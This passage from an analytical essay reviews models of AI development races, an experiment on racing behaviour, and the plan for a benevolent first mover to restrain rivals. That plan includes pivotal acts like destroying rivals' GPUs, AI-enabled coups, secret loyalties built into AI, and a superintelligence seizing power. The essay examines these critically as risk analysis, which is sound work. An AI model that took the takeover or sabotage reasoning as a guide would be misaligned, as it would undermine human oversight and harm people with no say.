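None of this makes the basic argument wrong, but 2/3 and 5/6 are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure a real company's enmity or convert its lead over a rival into a number between 0 and 1. It would be useful to know which conclusions still hold in models that give the competitors more choices.

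### Rivals who can catch up

In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn about a technology over time. At each turn, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. Using a more powerful version makes the state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both.

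In the 2013 model, a narrower lead never makes the front runner more careful. In this model, a close race can be safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. A state that is far behind may accept that it can't win. A bitter rival that is slightly behind is dangerous because it can still win, but only by cutting corners. If it catches up, it has less need to gamble, so the shared risk falls.

If the two sides are only moderately hostile, the side that is behind waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but think Russia might. Their results agree with the 2013 model that greater enmity, whenever it makes a difference, makes a disaster more likely.

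In the model, making a technology safer can also increase the total danger, because a state may respond by using a more powerful version that it would otherwise have left alone. This is most likely when enmity is low. Bitter rivals may already be using the riskiest versions, so making those safer simply reduces the danger. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always help.

The draft also describes a motive missing from the 2013 model. A state may use a risky technology early to stop its rival from using it recklessly. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly when he wanted to get ahead of careless AI builders. But both sides can reason this way at once if each believes it is the careful one.

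### Rivals who can see each other stop

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two papers in 2026 about firms that can watch each other and respond. One of them, *Racing to Ruin*, starts from a conversation at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement.

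In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology until they decide to stop, and stopping is permanent. Each step forward risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. A firm gains from continuing, even if its rival stands still, as long as the next step would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster. For example, it would continue if another month of work added 3% to its future profits and carried a 2% risk of disaster.

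When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends by the point where this calculation favors stopping, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, even though both are perfectly rational.

Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that each firm suspects the other might be a fanatic who will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. Better monitoring can make the moderate case worse at first, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's decision is tempted to let the rival stop first.

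In the second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, and disaster is a risk only while the leading firm is ahead of it. "Racing" means going at full speed whatever happens. "Pacing" means, roughly, that the firms settle into advancing together no faster than safety research.

Which of these can last depends on the yearly risk of disaster once the technology has outrun safety research. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits, β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the risk is constant,

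- below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing can last and permanent pacing cannot;
- between that level and (1 − *g*)α, either can last;
- above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last and racing cannot.

As an invented example, suppose α is 30% a year, β is 25% a year, and safety research moves at half of full speed. The firms will race if the risk is below 2.5% a year, and won't race forever if it is above 15%. In between, they face a trust dilemma, in which each would willingly slow down if it could count on the other to do the same.

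A risk of 2% a year adds up to about 18% over a decade. Most people would consider that appalling if the disaster were human extinction, but it isn't enough to slow these firms, because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms could sustain pacing more easily if they cared about anybody else's losses.

They also looked at what happens when firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival finds out, and so the harder it is to keep up a shared pace. (If the risk is high enough, pacing survives any delay.)

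The apparent conflict with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous arises because developers in the two models can respond to information differently. Teams in the 2013 model make a single choice, so they can respond to news of a close rival only by cutting their precautions further. Firms in the 2026 model can slow down when they see a rival do so. Real developers can surely adjust to each other over months or years, so the newer models are the better guide, and secrecy is more dangerous than openness. The 2013 result may still apply near the end of a race, when nobody has time to respond.

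### When safety and speed share a budget

Companies also have to decide how to divide their money, staff and computers between safety and speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that face this choice while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is smaller than a critical size. Firms still race in larger markets, even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

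If more firms share the same total industry resources, more of the total goes into speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that AGI then arrives with a higher risk of doom. This supports the 2013 conclusion about the number of teams, though it rests on quite different assumptions.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Subsidies for AI companies could therefore help or hurt. They list mergers, limits on resources and the cautious entry of a public developer among the policies that can help in some circumstances.

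### An attempt to estimate the size of the effect

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three AI companies during a "takeoff period" and gives figures in months and percentages. The period begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

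The three companies compete for a large commercial prize, and arriving early improves a company's odds of winning it. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys all three. Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research pace for every company, chosen to maximise their combined value.

| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
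| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule for three, delay of at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule for three, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the strength of the competition until the three companies chose to race at that speed. So the model estimates how much a common rule would help if the scenario were right, not how dangerous the present race is.

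The bottom row is also close to a complete halt, because the companies would put only 0.06% of their computing power into making AI more capable, compared with 50% in the race. It is hard to imagine anybody enforcing that for nearly six years. The rule with a one-year limit is a more realistic comparison, and it still leaves a 47% risk.

Gan's explanation of why the companies race is more useful than the totals. He asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a company accepted it. If the three companies decided together, 0.25% would be enough. A company deciding alone would require about 8.3%. Half a percentage point of the difference arises because each company bears only a third of the loss from the danger it adds. The other 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the prize.

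Removing the contest for the prize first would therefore close 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If each company already had to count all the danger it causes, removing the contest would close only 39% of the gap. Gan's average of the two is 65%, which falls to 44% if the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Competition for the prize clearly matters in this model, but so does the fact that the danger falls on everyone, which was Shulman's original point.

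One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the rule, the other two slow down only partly, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

Spending more on safety also helps, though less than one might hope. If every company had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, partly because the companies would respond by racing faster. Stafford and colleagues found the same kind of response between states. For this reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to have little effect on speed, since it covers safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast companies go.

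Gan's race could end without a rule if every company published its findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would move all of them closer to the danger, so they would slow down. This is an unexpected point in favour of the open-source plan that Yudkowsky published in 2000. But Gan warns that real companies publish late and withhold some work, which brings the race back, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

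### What people did in an experimental race

All these results depend on competitors responding to incentives as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338, in 172 pairs.

Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

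Winners who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

Over nine rounds, the expected length of the game, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. So in the two riskier groups, players could expect far fewer points if both raced than if both played safe.

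They raced anyway. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and there was no sign of it. Nor did a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a separate gamble, predict who would choose Unsafe. The 10% group, which they added later, did differ from the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper has this difference the wrong way round.)

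After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high (1.8 to 2.4 times, depending on the analysis) if the other player had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. A player with a 58% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 65% chance when one step behind. This result is barely significant by the usual statistical standard (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113).

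Among players who had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the pattern was reversed, and those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. In a simpler analysis that ignores these combinations, players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe slightly less often, if anything. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned beforehand, the effects of copying and position both narrowly miss significance. The experiment therefore gives fair evidence that people become reckless in response to others' recklessness, but only weak evidence that they do so because they have fallen behind.

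The experiment differs greatly from the situation of an AI company. The players were strangers competing for £2, with no board, regulator or reputation to worry about. More importantly, a setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas in the problem Shulman describes, an AI disaster would hurt everyone. The experiment therefore didn't test how people behave when they are risking other people's lives. It also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

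The gap is even wider for states, which have more than one rival and can negotiate, spy or threaten. The copying is the part most likely to carry over, because companies and governments watch their rivals and can easily excuse their own choices to a board or a parliament by saying that a rival did it first.

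## What must be true for a benevolent winner to hold back the others

In most models of the race, competitors take risks because a rival is close behind or might get ahead. But in the 2013 model, a front runner can be completely safe if its lead is at least as large as its rival's enmity. So one answer to a dangerous race is for the most careful competitor to win by a wide margin and then stop anyone else from being reckless. Drexler, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all took this idea seriously long before anyone had modelled the race.

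### The plan at its strongest

Drexler set out his version in *Engines of Creation*. He called whoever was ahead in nanotechnology and AI the leading force, and in 1986 he thought the industrial democracies together held that position. He wanted them to keep a lead comfortable enough that they never had to choose between being careful and being first, but he didn't want them to conquer anybody.

Researchers would do the early work in sealed laboratories, small closed devices in which they could build and test molecular machines by remote control. Information could get out, but any attempt to open the device would destroy everything inside. Many people could then learn to use assemblers without having a replicator they could release.

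Active shields would come next. These are automated defences with built-in limits that stop anyone from using them to attack. Drexler imagined the defence against dangerous replicators as something like an immune system spread through the environment. Meanwhile, the leading force would reassure its rivals by working through open institutions with checks on their power.

This plan has merit because a state with only shields couldn't attack even if it wanted to, whereas a state with overwhelming missiles can only promise not to fire them. The plan's weakness is that it limits the shields but not the factories that make them. Anyone who can quickly build a worldwide immune system can presumably build a worldwide army too, so rivals would still have to trust the people who run the factories.

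Yudkowsky's plan in *The Plan to Singularity* is to create a mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe. This requires far fewer people to behave well. No alliance has to hold together for decades, and nobody has to design shields in advance, because the AI would work out what to do. But the plan depends entirely on that one mind.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the kind of world that both plans aim at. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful friendly machine would qualify. Even a moral code might, if it required people to favour others who followed it and they could reliably spot cheats. All of these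 could solve problems that need everyone to cooperate, such as stopping an arms race.

Bostrom imagines one kind of singleton, a superintelligence that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. Like a liberal democracy, it could leave room for many kinds of people pursuing different goals.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead great enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chooses. The 2005 paper already contains the idea. A group with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that mattered most for its security.

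Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. That trend is some reason to expect a singleton one day, but not to expect that a well-meaning first mover will create it.

For that to happen, at least six things have to be true:

1. The first mover's lead lasts longer than it needs to act.
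2. It can find every rival project.
3. It can stop them without starting the war it fears.
4. It wants to restrain them and not merely to rule.
5. Its intention survives its own transformation, if it becomes superintelligent or hands its power to something that is.
6. Its rivals don't strike first.

Nobody knows how to guarantee the fifth condition. The other five depend on more familiar things, such as how technology spreads and how frightened states behave.

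### Whether anyone gets far enough ahead

Gubrud feared a nanotechnology war as much as Yudkowsky did, but he didn't think a benevolent winner would prevent it. He expected assemblers to cost steeply more the earlier a state wanted them, so a lead of a few years would be very expensive, and countries that couldn't afford a crash programme wouldn't be far behind. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he writes that a state that did get ahead would have "at most a few years" to choose between imposing a world order and facing an armed competitor.

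He accepted that a state with a large enough lead could disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties. But he didn't believe any state would get such a lead, because its rivals would have to stand still. He saw the same mistake in the Pentagon's plans of the 1990s, which treated the easy victory over Iraq in 1991 as a guide to future wars, even though Iraq's weapons were a generation behind and it had no allies.

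A leading force can also lose its position for reasons unrelated to the technology, so a plan that needs a comfortable lead for decades depends on a good deal of political luck. In 2006, Drexler noted that the Soviet Union had fallen since he wrote *Engines of Creation*, that China "awoke", and that the United States stood unchallenged as a military power. Twenty years later, the United States is in a race with China.

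Hanson thought leads in AI would be small too. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in 2008 in a series of blog posts, which were later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that improves its own tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can "take over the world". He asked what would make anyone believe such a business plan.

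The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed any crucial idea. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

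Hanson also said that the best competitor's lead grows when early wins make later ones easier or when success depends on a few crucial design choices, and shrinks when competitors can learn from one another, share standards or need one another's products. He thought information had come to leak much more easily over history, and that this was why farming and industry had spread with less inequality between winners and losers than earlier transitions.

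Yudkowsky accepted these factors but added others, including what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team hadn't. An AI that redesigned itself would put its output back into its own improvement faster than any group of engineers. It might also seize all the poorly defended computers on the internet and defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should gain more from their early wins than human teams with good tools.

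The narrow gaps between the leading AI companies in 2026 support Hanson's view so far. The companies have hired from the same pool of researchers and built on many of the same published ideas, which is the kind of leakage he described. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AI does most of the research, and the present gaps don't test that.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a broader case against expecting a winner in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Nobody won the electricity race in a way that mattered for long. Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. He thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. Stealth bombers are more typical, since America's rivals had planes that were a little less stealthy. A country two years behind in AI would likewise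 have slightly worse AI.

He makes an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which an AI that passes some threshold improves itself enormously overnight. That would produce a real winner, but he thinks the winner would be "pretty doomed", because nobody would have time to correct the AI at one level before it reached the next. This is a serious problem for the plan, because a faster takeoff makes the first condition more likely to hold but the fifth less likely.

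Alexander's comparison may understate what a modest lead can do. Slightly better AI in every factory, laboratory and command post could add up to the few-to-one advantage that worried Gubrud, though this would happen slowly and rivals would see it happening.

A careful leader also has to test its system properly and then build the means to monitor and stop everyone else, all before its rivals catch up. Suppose a project is twelve months ahead, and the testing takes five months and the building nine. Its lead is two months too short. If its AI makes all this work three times faster, the whole job takes less than five months and the lead is ample. If the AI speeds up only the testing, the job takes almost eleven months, and one delayed factory could use up the remaining time. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends on how much of the work can be done on a computer.

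### Whether it can find every rival

A first mover that stops all but one of its rivals may have achieved very little. Suppose there are twenty rival projects and the first mover has a 95% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, it has only about a 36% chance of finding all twenty.

Some projects are easier to find than others. Gubrud thought on-site inspectors could verify a promise not to mass-produce weapons, because the factories and stockpiles would be hard to hide. A design team with a computer would be much harder to find. Training a leading AI system currently takes large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and many specialised chips, so a search could begin there. But Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that faster computers let less and less capable groups build an AI. If he was right, the winner would have to keep searching indefinitely, and the search would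 get harder every year.

Bostrom expected that better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, would make a singleton easier to create, but that wider use of cryptography would make some centralised kinds harder to create.

Active shields would avoid part of this problem because they can respond once a dangerous replicator appears, without anyone having to find the people designing it. That may work for replicators that need time to multiply. It would work much less well against a hostile superintelligence, which might be beyond anyone's control by the time a shield detected it. To prevent that, the winner would have to inspect AI development in progress, and a system that can inspect every computer in the world can also be used to watch everyone who owns one.

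### Stopping them without a war

States with nuclear weapons would be the hardest to stop. Gubrud thought those weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined. Even then, he doubted that politicians would dare attack a large nuclear arsenal. He thought leaders in a democracy would recoil from starting a war against a large power that hadn't provoked them, even if they had already disarmed its missiles.

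He was describing human leaders. A superintelligence might not hesitate in this way, so this doubt is weaker against Yudkowsky's plan than against Drexler's. But if the winner is human, the scruples that make it benevolent may also stop it from acting.

The winner would also have to know how its rivals could respond, because even a better-armed attacker could make a disastrous mistake about a single local commander. According to Gubrud, the Soviet commander in Cuba in 1962 had standing orders to respond to an attack with tactical nuclear weapons. If President Kennedy had attacked at once, as his top military advisers recommended, a general nuclear war would probably have followed.

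People who worry about AI have argued over a version of this condition under the name "pivotal act", a single action large enough to put the world on a safer course. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that even if a careful group builds an AI that does what the group wants, other groups will soon be able to build their own, and one of them will get it wrong and kill everyone. He concludes that while only one or a few groups have such an AI, somebody must use it to prevent the rest from building a dangerous one.

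His standard example was to burn all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He said he didn't advocate this, and meant it as a slight overestimate of how much power the task would take. He also thought nobody could name an act that would work and that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out.

Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, had attacked this line of argument two months earlier, without naming Yudkowsky. He said he had heard dozens of people, some joking and at least a dozen entirely serious, propose that the first group with a safe AI should forcibly shut down all other projects. He wrote that the group might hack rivals and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, run mass propaganda campaigns to have them closed by law, or threaten them until they closed themselves.

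Critch agreed that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that one careless project might be enough, but he denied that the first group to succeed must therefore be the one to stop the others. He thought a company would probably develop other surprising capabilities long before it had such an AI. It could demonstrate these to neutral, influential outsiders, who could then help regulate everyone. He even supported developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency without hurting people, though he objected to AI companies planning it.

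His practical reasons concerned how such a plan affects the people who hold it. A company that intends to sabotage its rivals will hire people who can tolerate that, and they will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders or, as the company grows, with one another. Once they have a powerful system, they will be under pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

Some commenters thought Critch had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. One wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who favour a pivotal act mostly expect governments not to listen, so telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help. Another commenter asked why a safe AI couldn't protect people by developing vaccines, deterring attacks and helping rivals strike deals. That commenter later conceded that a safe project might be too slow, and that a less cautious one could overtake it.

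A third comment seems to me to be—

on balance—the most useful of the three. It describes a trade-off between technical and political ability. A group that can persuade nobody needs an AI powerful enough to override everyone, while a group that can persuade governments can manage with a much weaker one, and weaker systems are easier to test and make safe. Critch liked this way of putting it. It also gives careful developers a reason to try persuasion first even if they expect it to fall short, because every government they win over reduces what they need their AI to do.

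In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that many people and institutions could change the world's course through many acts. He accepted that this would be harder to coordinate but thought the risks might be less extreme. The White House accord of September 2026 shows that evidence can persuade companies and a government to sign an agreement, which is more than the pessimists expected. But the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, which is what a pivotal act is meant to do.

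### Whether the winner would rather rule

Yudkowsky complained during his debate with Hanson that people confuse being dominant with being domineering. He wrote in a comment there that a mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly if it "doesn't run around killing people or telling them what to do". This is logically right, because power doesn't determine what its holder wants.

Alexander goes further, arguing that almost anyone would be a good enough ruler after a singularity, because there would be so much wealth that nobody would need to fight over it. He says China's leader Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. The ruler would only have to avoid being a sadist and sometimes take the superintelligence's advice. Alexander thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet that standard,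 though he admits that some ideologues wouldn't.

This argument describes a ruler who is already perfectly secure, but a first mover has to restrain its rivals before it reaches that point, while it is very powerful and still has a great deal to fear. By Alexander's own explanation, rulers build camps when they are in that position. Some rulers also want obedience or religious conformity for its own sake, however rich they are.

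Until now, would-be tyrants have also needed many people to help them. Gubrud pointed out that people get tired, make mistakes and "resist being herded into senseless wars". A fully automated military would do none of these things. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops the same worry in detail. A coup usually needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI systems that can do their jobs would remove that check.

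They describe three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that others, including the armed forces, then use. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems, and so be far better than anyone else at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Their remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties, and making sure several independent groups have access to the most capable ones.

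The last remedy conflicts with the plan for a benevolent winner, which works only if one group has abilities that nobody else can match. The plan deliberately creates one of the main conditions for a coup and relies on the character of the people in charge to prevent one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs one of the companies more likely to win, lists AI companies among the possible abusers of this power.

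Recovering from a mistake would also be unusually hard. When a single state goes bad today, Bostrom notes, others may overtake it, invade it or take in the people who leave, and their example may encourage reform. A singleton has no neighbours to do any of this, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. He suggests that a singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it as a precaution, but presumably only a good one would do so.

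### Rule without consent

Even a benevolent winner that never abuses its position would decide, for eight billion people who had no say, which technologies they may develop and who will enforce that decision. Someone can object to this without expecting bad results.

*The Plan to Singularity* shows how easily well-meaning people can end up planning to leave everyone else without a say. In the easiest and safest path it describes, politicians don't interfere, supercomputer companies either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when it runs its final program, and opponents of technology are ideally busy worrying about something else. Yudkowsky also wanted his supporters to be ready to evade regulation if they couldn't prevent it, if necessary by moving the work to Australia or China. He noticed the ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory, but called it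 somewhat moot because everyone would hear about the project eventually. Hearing about the project would not give people a say in it.

A winner could defend holding back its rivals without permission by arguing that nobody needs permission to stop a murder. If a careless project might kill everyone, its owners are also imposing a risk on eight billion people without asking, and a winner that stops them is protecting people who never agreed to that risk. This is a good defence, but it also counts against everyone who races, including the winner before it won.

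But the defence covers only stopping things that are clearly about to kill people. To keep its position, a winner would have to judge which research might lead to danger years later, and people would disagree about many of those judgments. Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton also has effective control over taxes and territory, which goes well beyond handling emergencies. A winner that destroyed one dangerous laboratory and then gave up its power would need much less justification than one that kept it.

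Consent afterwards wouldn't settle the matter either, because people might well be grateful, but their approval can't show much if they have no way of removing the winner. This favours arrangements set up in advance. Bostrom thinks a singleton created before anyone has a decisive advantage could share the benefits more fairly. Gubrud also concluded that the world would eventually need "a single global regime", but he wanted nations to build it by mutual agreement and keep the right to make local laws.

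### Whether the rivals wait

Rivals will judge a first mover's plan for themselves. A benevolent leader does much the same things as an aggressive one until it acts. Both build a lead, find out where their rivals' projects are and develop ways to shut them down.

Suppose a rival state values life under a benevolent leader at 80 points (it would rather lead the world itself) and being conquered at 0. It expects an immediate attack on the leader's laboratories to turn out badly, but still values that outcome at 50. It does better to attack if it puts the chance of conquest above 37.5%. If the leader is also improving so quickly that an attack next year would be worth only 10, a rival that puts the chance at 40% has to attack now or give up the option. Even a sincere leader could therefore be attacked, because its rival acts on what it suspects.

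The weaker state might get very little warning before it lost its weapons. Gubrud, for example, imagined insect-sized machines creeping into missile bases. States have traditionally put up with spying in peacetime, but if the weaker state discovered these machines, it might get no further warning, so it would have to decide very quickly whether to use its weapons.

Critch expected the same reaction from companies. If one of them plans to disable the others, departing employees will eventually tell people. Its rivals will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to avoid coming second. In 2008, Hanson made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's way of thinking, warning that people who believe the other side wants total victory may conclude that they must never cooperate with it. The plan can therefore make the race worse years before anybody wins it.

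Drexler's open institutions are the best available way to calm rivals, who have less need to guess about a project they can see inside. But Hanson listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together, so a leader that reveals enough to calm its rivals may also show them how to catch up. Secrecy protects the lead and makes an attack less likely for as long as the secret holds. If it gets out, the leader has to explain why it hid a plan to control everyone, even if the plan was meant to benefit them.

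A leader could perhaps show outsiders its safeguards and chain of command while keeping its technical methods private. That would help ease the fear that one faction might take over. It would do less to reassure a rival government that objects to the whole plan, however well the leader runs it.

### What the odds come to

If the six conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

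| Chance of each condition | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|
| 95% | 74% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 50% | under 2% |

For the plan to be more likely than not to work, each of the six conditions would need about an 89% chance of being met. A critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by adding more conditions and multiplying their probabilities, so it matters whether these six are really separate.

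The conditions aren't independent. A bigger lead gives the winner more time, better surveillance and safer ways of stopping its rivals, so the first three conditions tend to hold or fail together. If they always did, they would count as a single condition with an 80% chance, and the chance of meeting every condition would rise to 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

That same larger lead makes the other three conditions less likely to hold. A winner that can do anything has less reason to accept limits, and rivals who see a huge lead coming have more reason to attack. If the lead came from an AI rapidly improving itself, there was also less time to check the AI's goals.

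Suppose, for example, that the lead is equally likely to be large or small. If it is large, the first three conditions each have a 98% chance of holding and the last three each have a 62% chance. If it is small, these figures are reversed. Each condition still averages 80%, but the chance that all six hold is now 22%. If all six instead had a 98% chance with a large lead and a 62% chance with a small one, the chance that all six hold would be 47%.

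So the links between the conditions could raise or lower the total, but on these figures they change it less than a realistic estimate of the lead would. Gubrud, Hanson and Alexander all give reasons to put the first condition well below 80%. If it has a 30% chance, and the other five remain independent at 80% each, the total falls to about 10%.

The harm depends on which condition fails, so a low chance that all of them hold doesn't necessarily mean a high chance of catastrophe. If the lead runs out before the winner has acted, the world returns to an ordinary race. If the winner starts a war, provokes an attack or decides to rule, the result could be far worse than the race it wanted to end. A front runner that isn't sure of its lead would therefore do less harm by leaving its rivals alone than by trying to stop them and failing.

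## What if the first to gain superhuman power is not human?

Superhuman power may end up with something that isn't human, although people who hope for a benevolent winner usually have a particular group of people in mind. In Yudkowsky's plan, the winning programmers hand control to a machine, and in den Otter's, the winners turn themselves into something no longer human. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, makes the related point that the AI itself may win the race. Whatever holds power after the race will act on its own goals, so the builders' goodwill protects people only if it carries over to those goals.

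A small formula shows how much this matters. Let *g* be the chance that the builders mean well, *c* the chance that the superintelligence ends up with the goals they intended, and *k* the chance that it turns out kind when it doesn't. Then

**chance of a benevolent superintelligence = *cg* + (1 − *c*)*k*.**

Suppose *k* is 10%, and builders who certainly mean well replace builders who are as likely to be bad as good. If *c* is 80%, the chance of a benevolent superintelligence rises from 42% to 82%. If *c* is only 20%, it rises from 18% to 28%. Well-meaning builders may try harder to raise *c*, but they can still fail if they don't know how.

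### An AI designed to be kind

Yudkowsky preferred an AI to an upgraded human because people could inspect an AI's design. In March 1999, during the quarrel with den Otter, he told list member Mike Lorrey that he wouldn't trust any mind whose source code he couldn't see, and that he would trust Elisson, the AI he was planning, over himself. In July he told den Otter that human minds were too messy to tolerate changes to their architecture, so an upgraded human was far more likely than an AI to go destructively insane. den Otter replied that an AI would start out as a flawed human creation and deserved no more trust than its programmers.

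Inspection also helps less than Yudkowsky expected. Developers now train a system instead of writing its goals in code, and the result is an enormous collection of numbers that they only partly understand. Such an AI lacks most of the advantage he claimed it would have over a human brain.

Even in 1999 Yudkowsky wasn't confident that a superhuman AI would be kind. Paul Hughes, who had joined the argument with den Otter, asked him why it should be. Two days later Yudkowsky put the chance at 50%, because he found the evidence so conflicting. On 1 August he told den Otter that his estimate was 10% on some days and 70% on others.

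His only outside evidence was that no alien superintelligence seems to have reached Earth. Some galaxies are much older than ours, so he thought that if superintelligences consumed everything they could reach, one should have consumed the Earth by now. But if they were helpful, they should have sent robots to help. den Otter suggested that humans might simply be the first intelligent species, and the evidence doesn't seem to favour either side.

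The builders' intentions matter only if their AI keeps the goals they give it. In a March 2000 message that den Otter quotes, Yudkowsky argued that if some force pushes every sufficiently advanced mind towards the same ultimate goals, nobody can do anything about it, and it makes no difference whether the mind began as a program or a person. If no such force exists, a programmer could give an AI goals that it would keep pursuing for lack of anything better to do. He called this tendency "momentum".

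den Otter thought a goal like helping humans was as arbitrary as a favourite colour, whereas any mind must survive to get anything done. But a mind with an arbitrary goal has no obvious reason to drop it, and wanting to survive is compatible with wanting to help people. His worry about a glitch is harder to answer, because an error could change the AI's goals even if it had no reason to change them itself.

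It also wasn't clear in 1999 that Yudkowsky wanted to pass on goodwill towards humanity. He told den Otter that he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right" and that the first superintelligences should decide whether to replace people or upload them. He would have opposed anyone who tried to program human extinction into the first AIs, and anyone who demanded human survival at all costs. People who backed him then for his good intentions might have been surprised that he didn't insist on human survival. By 2000, though, his proposed Sysop had instructions to protect people, and his work on Friendly AI followed.

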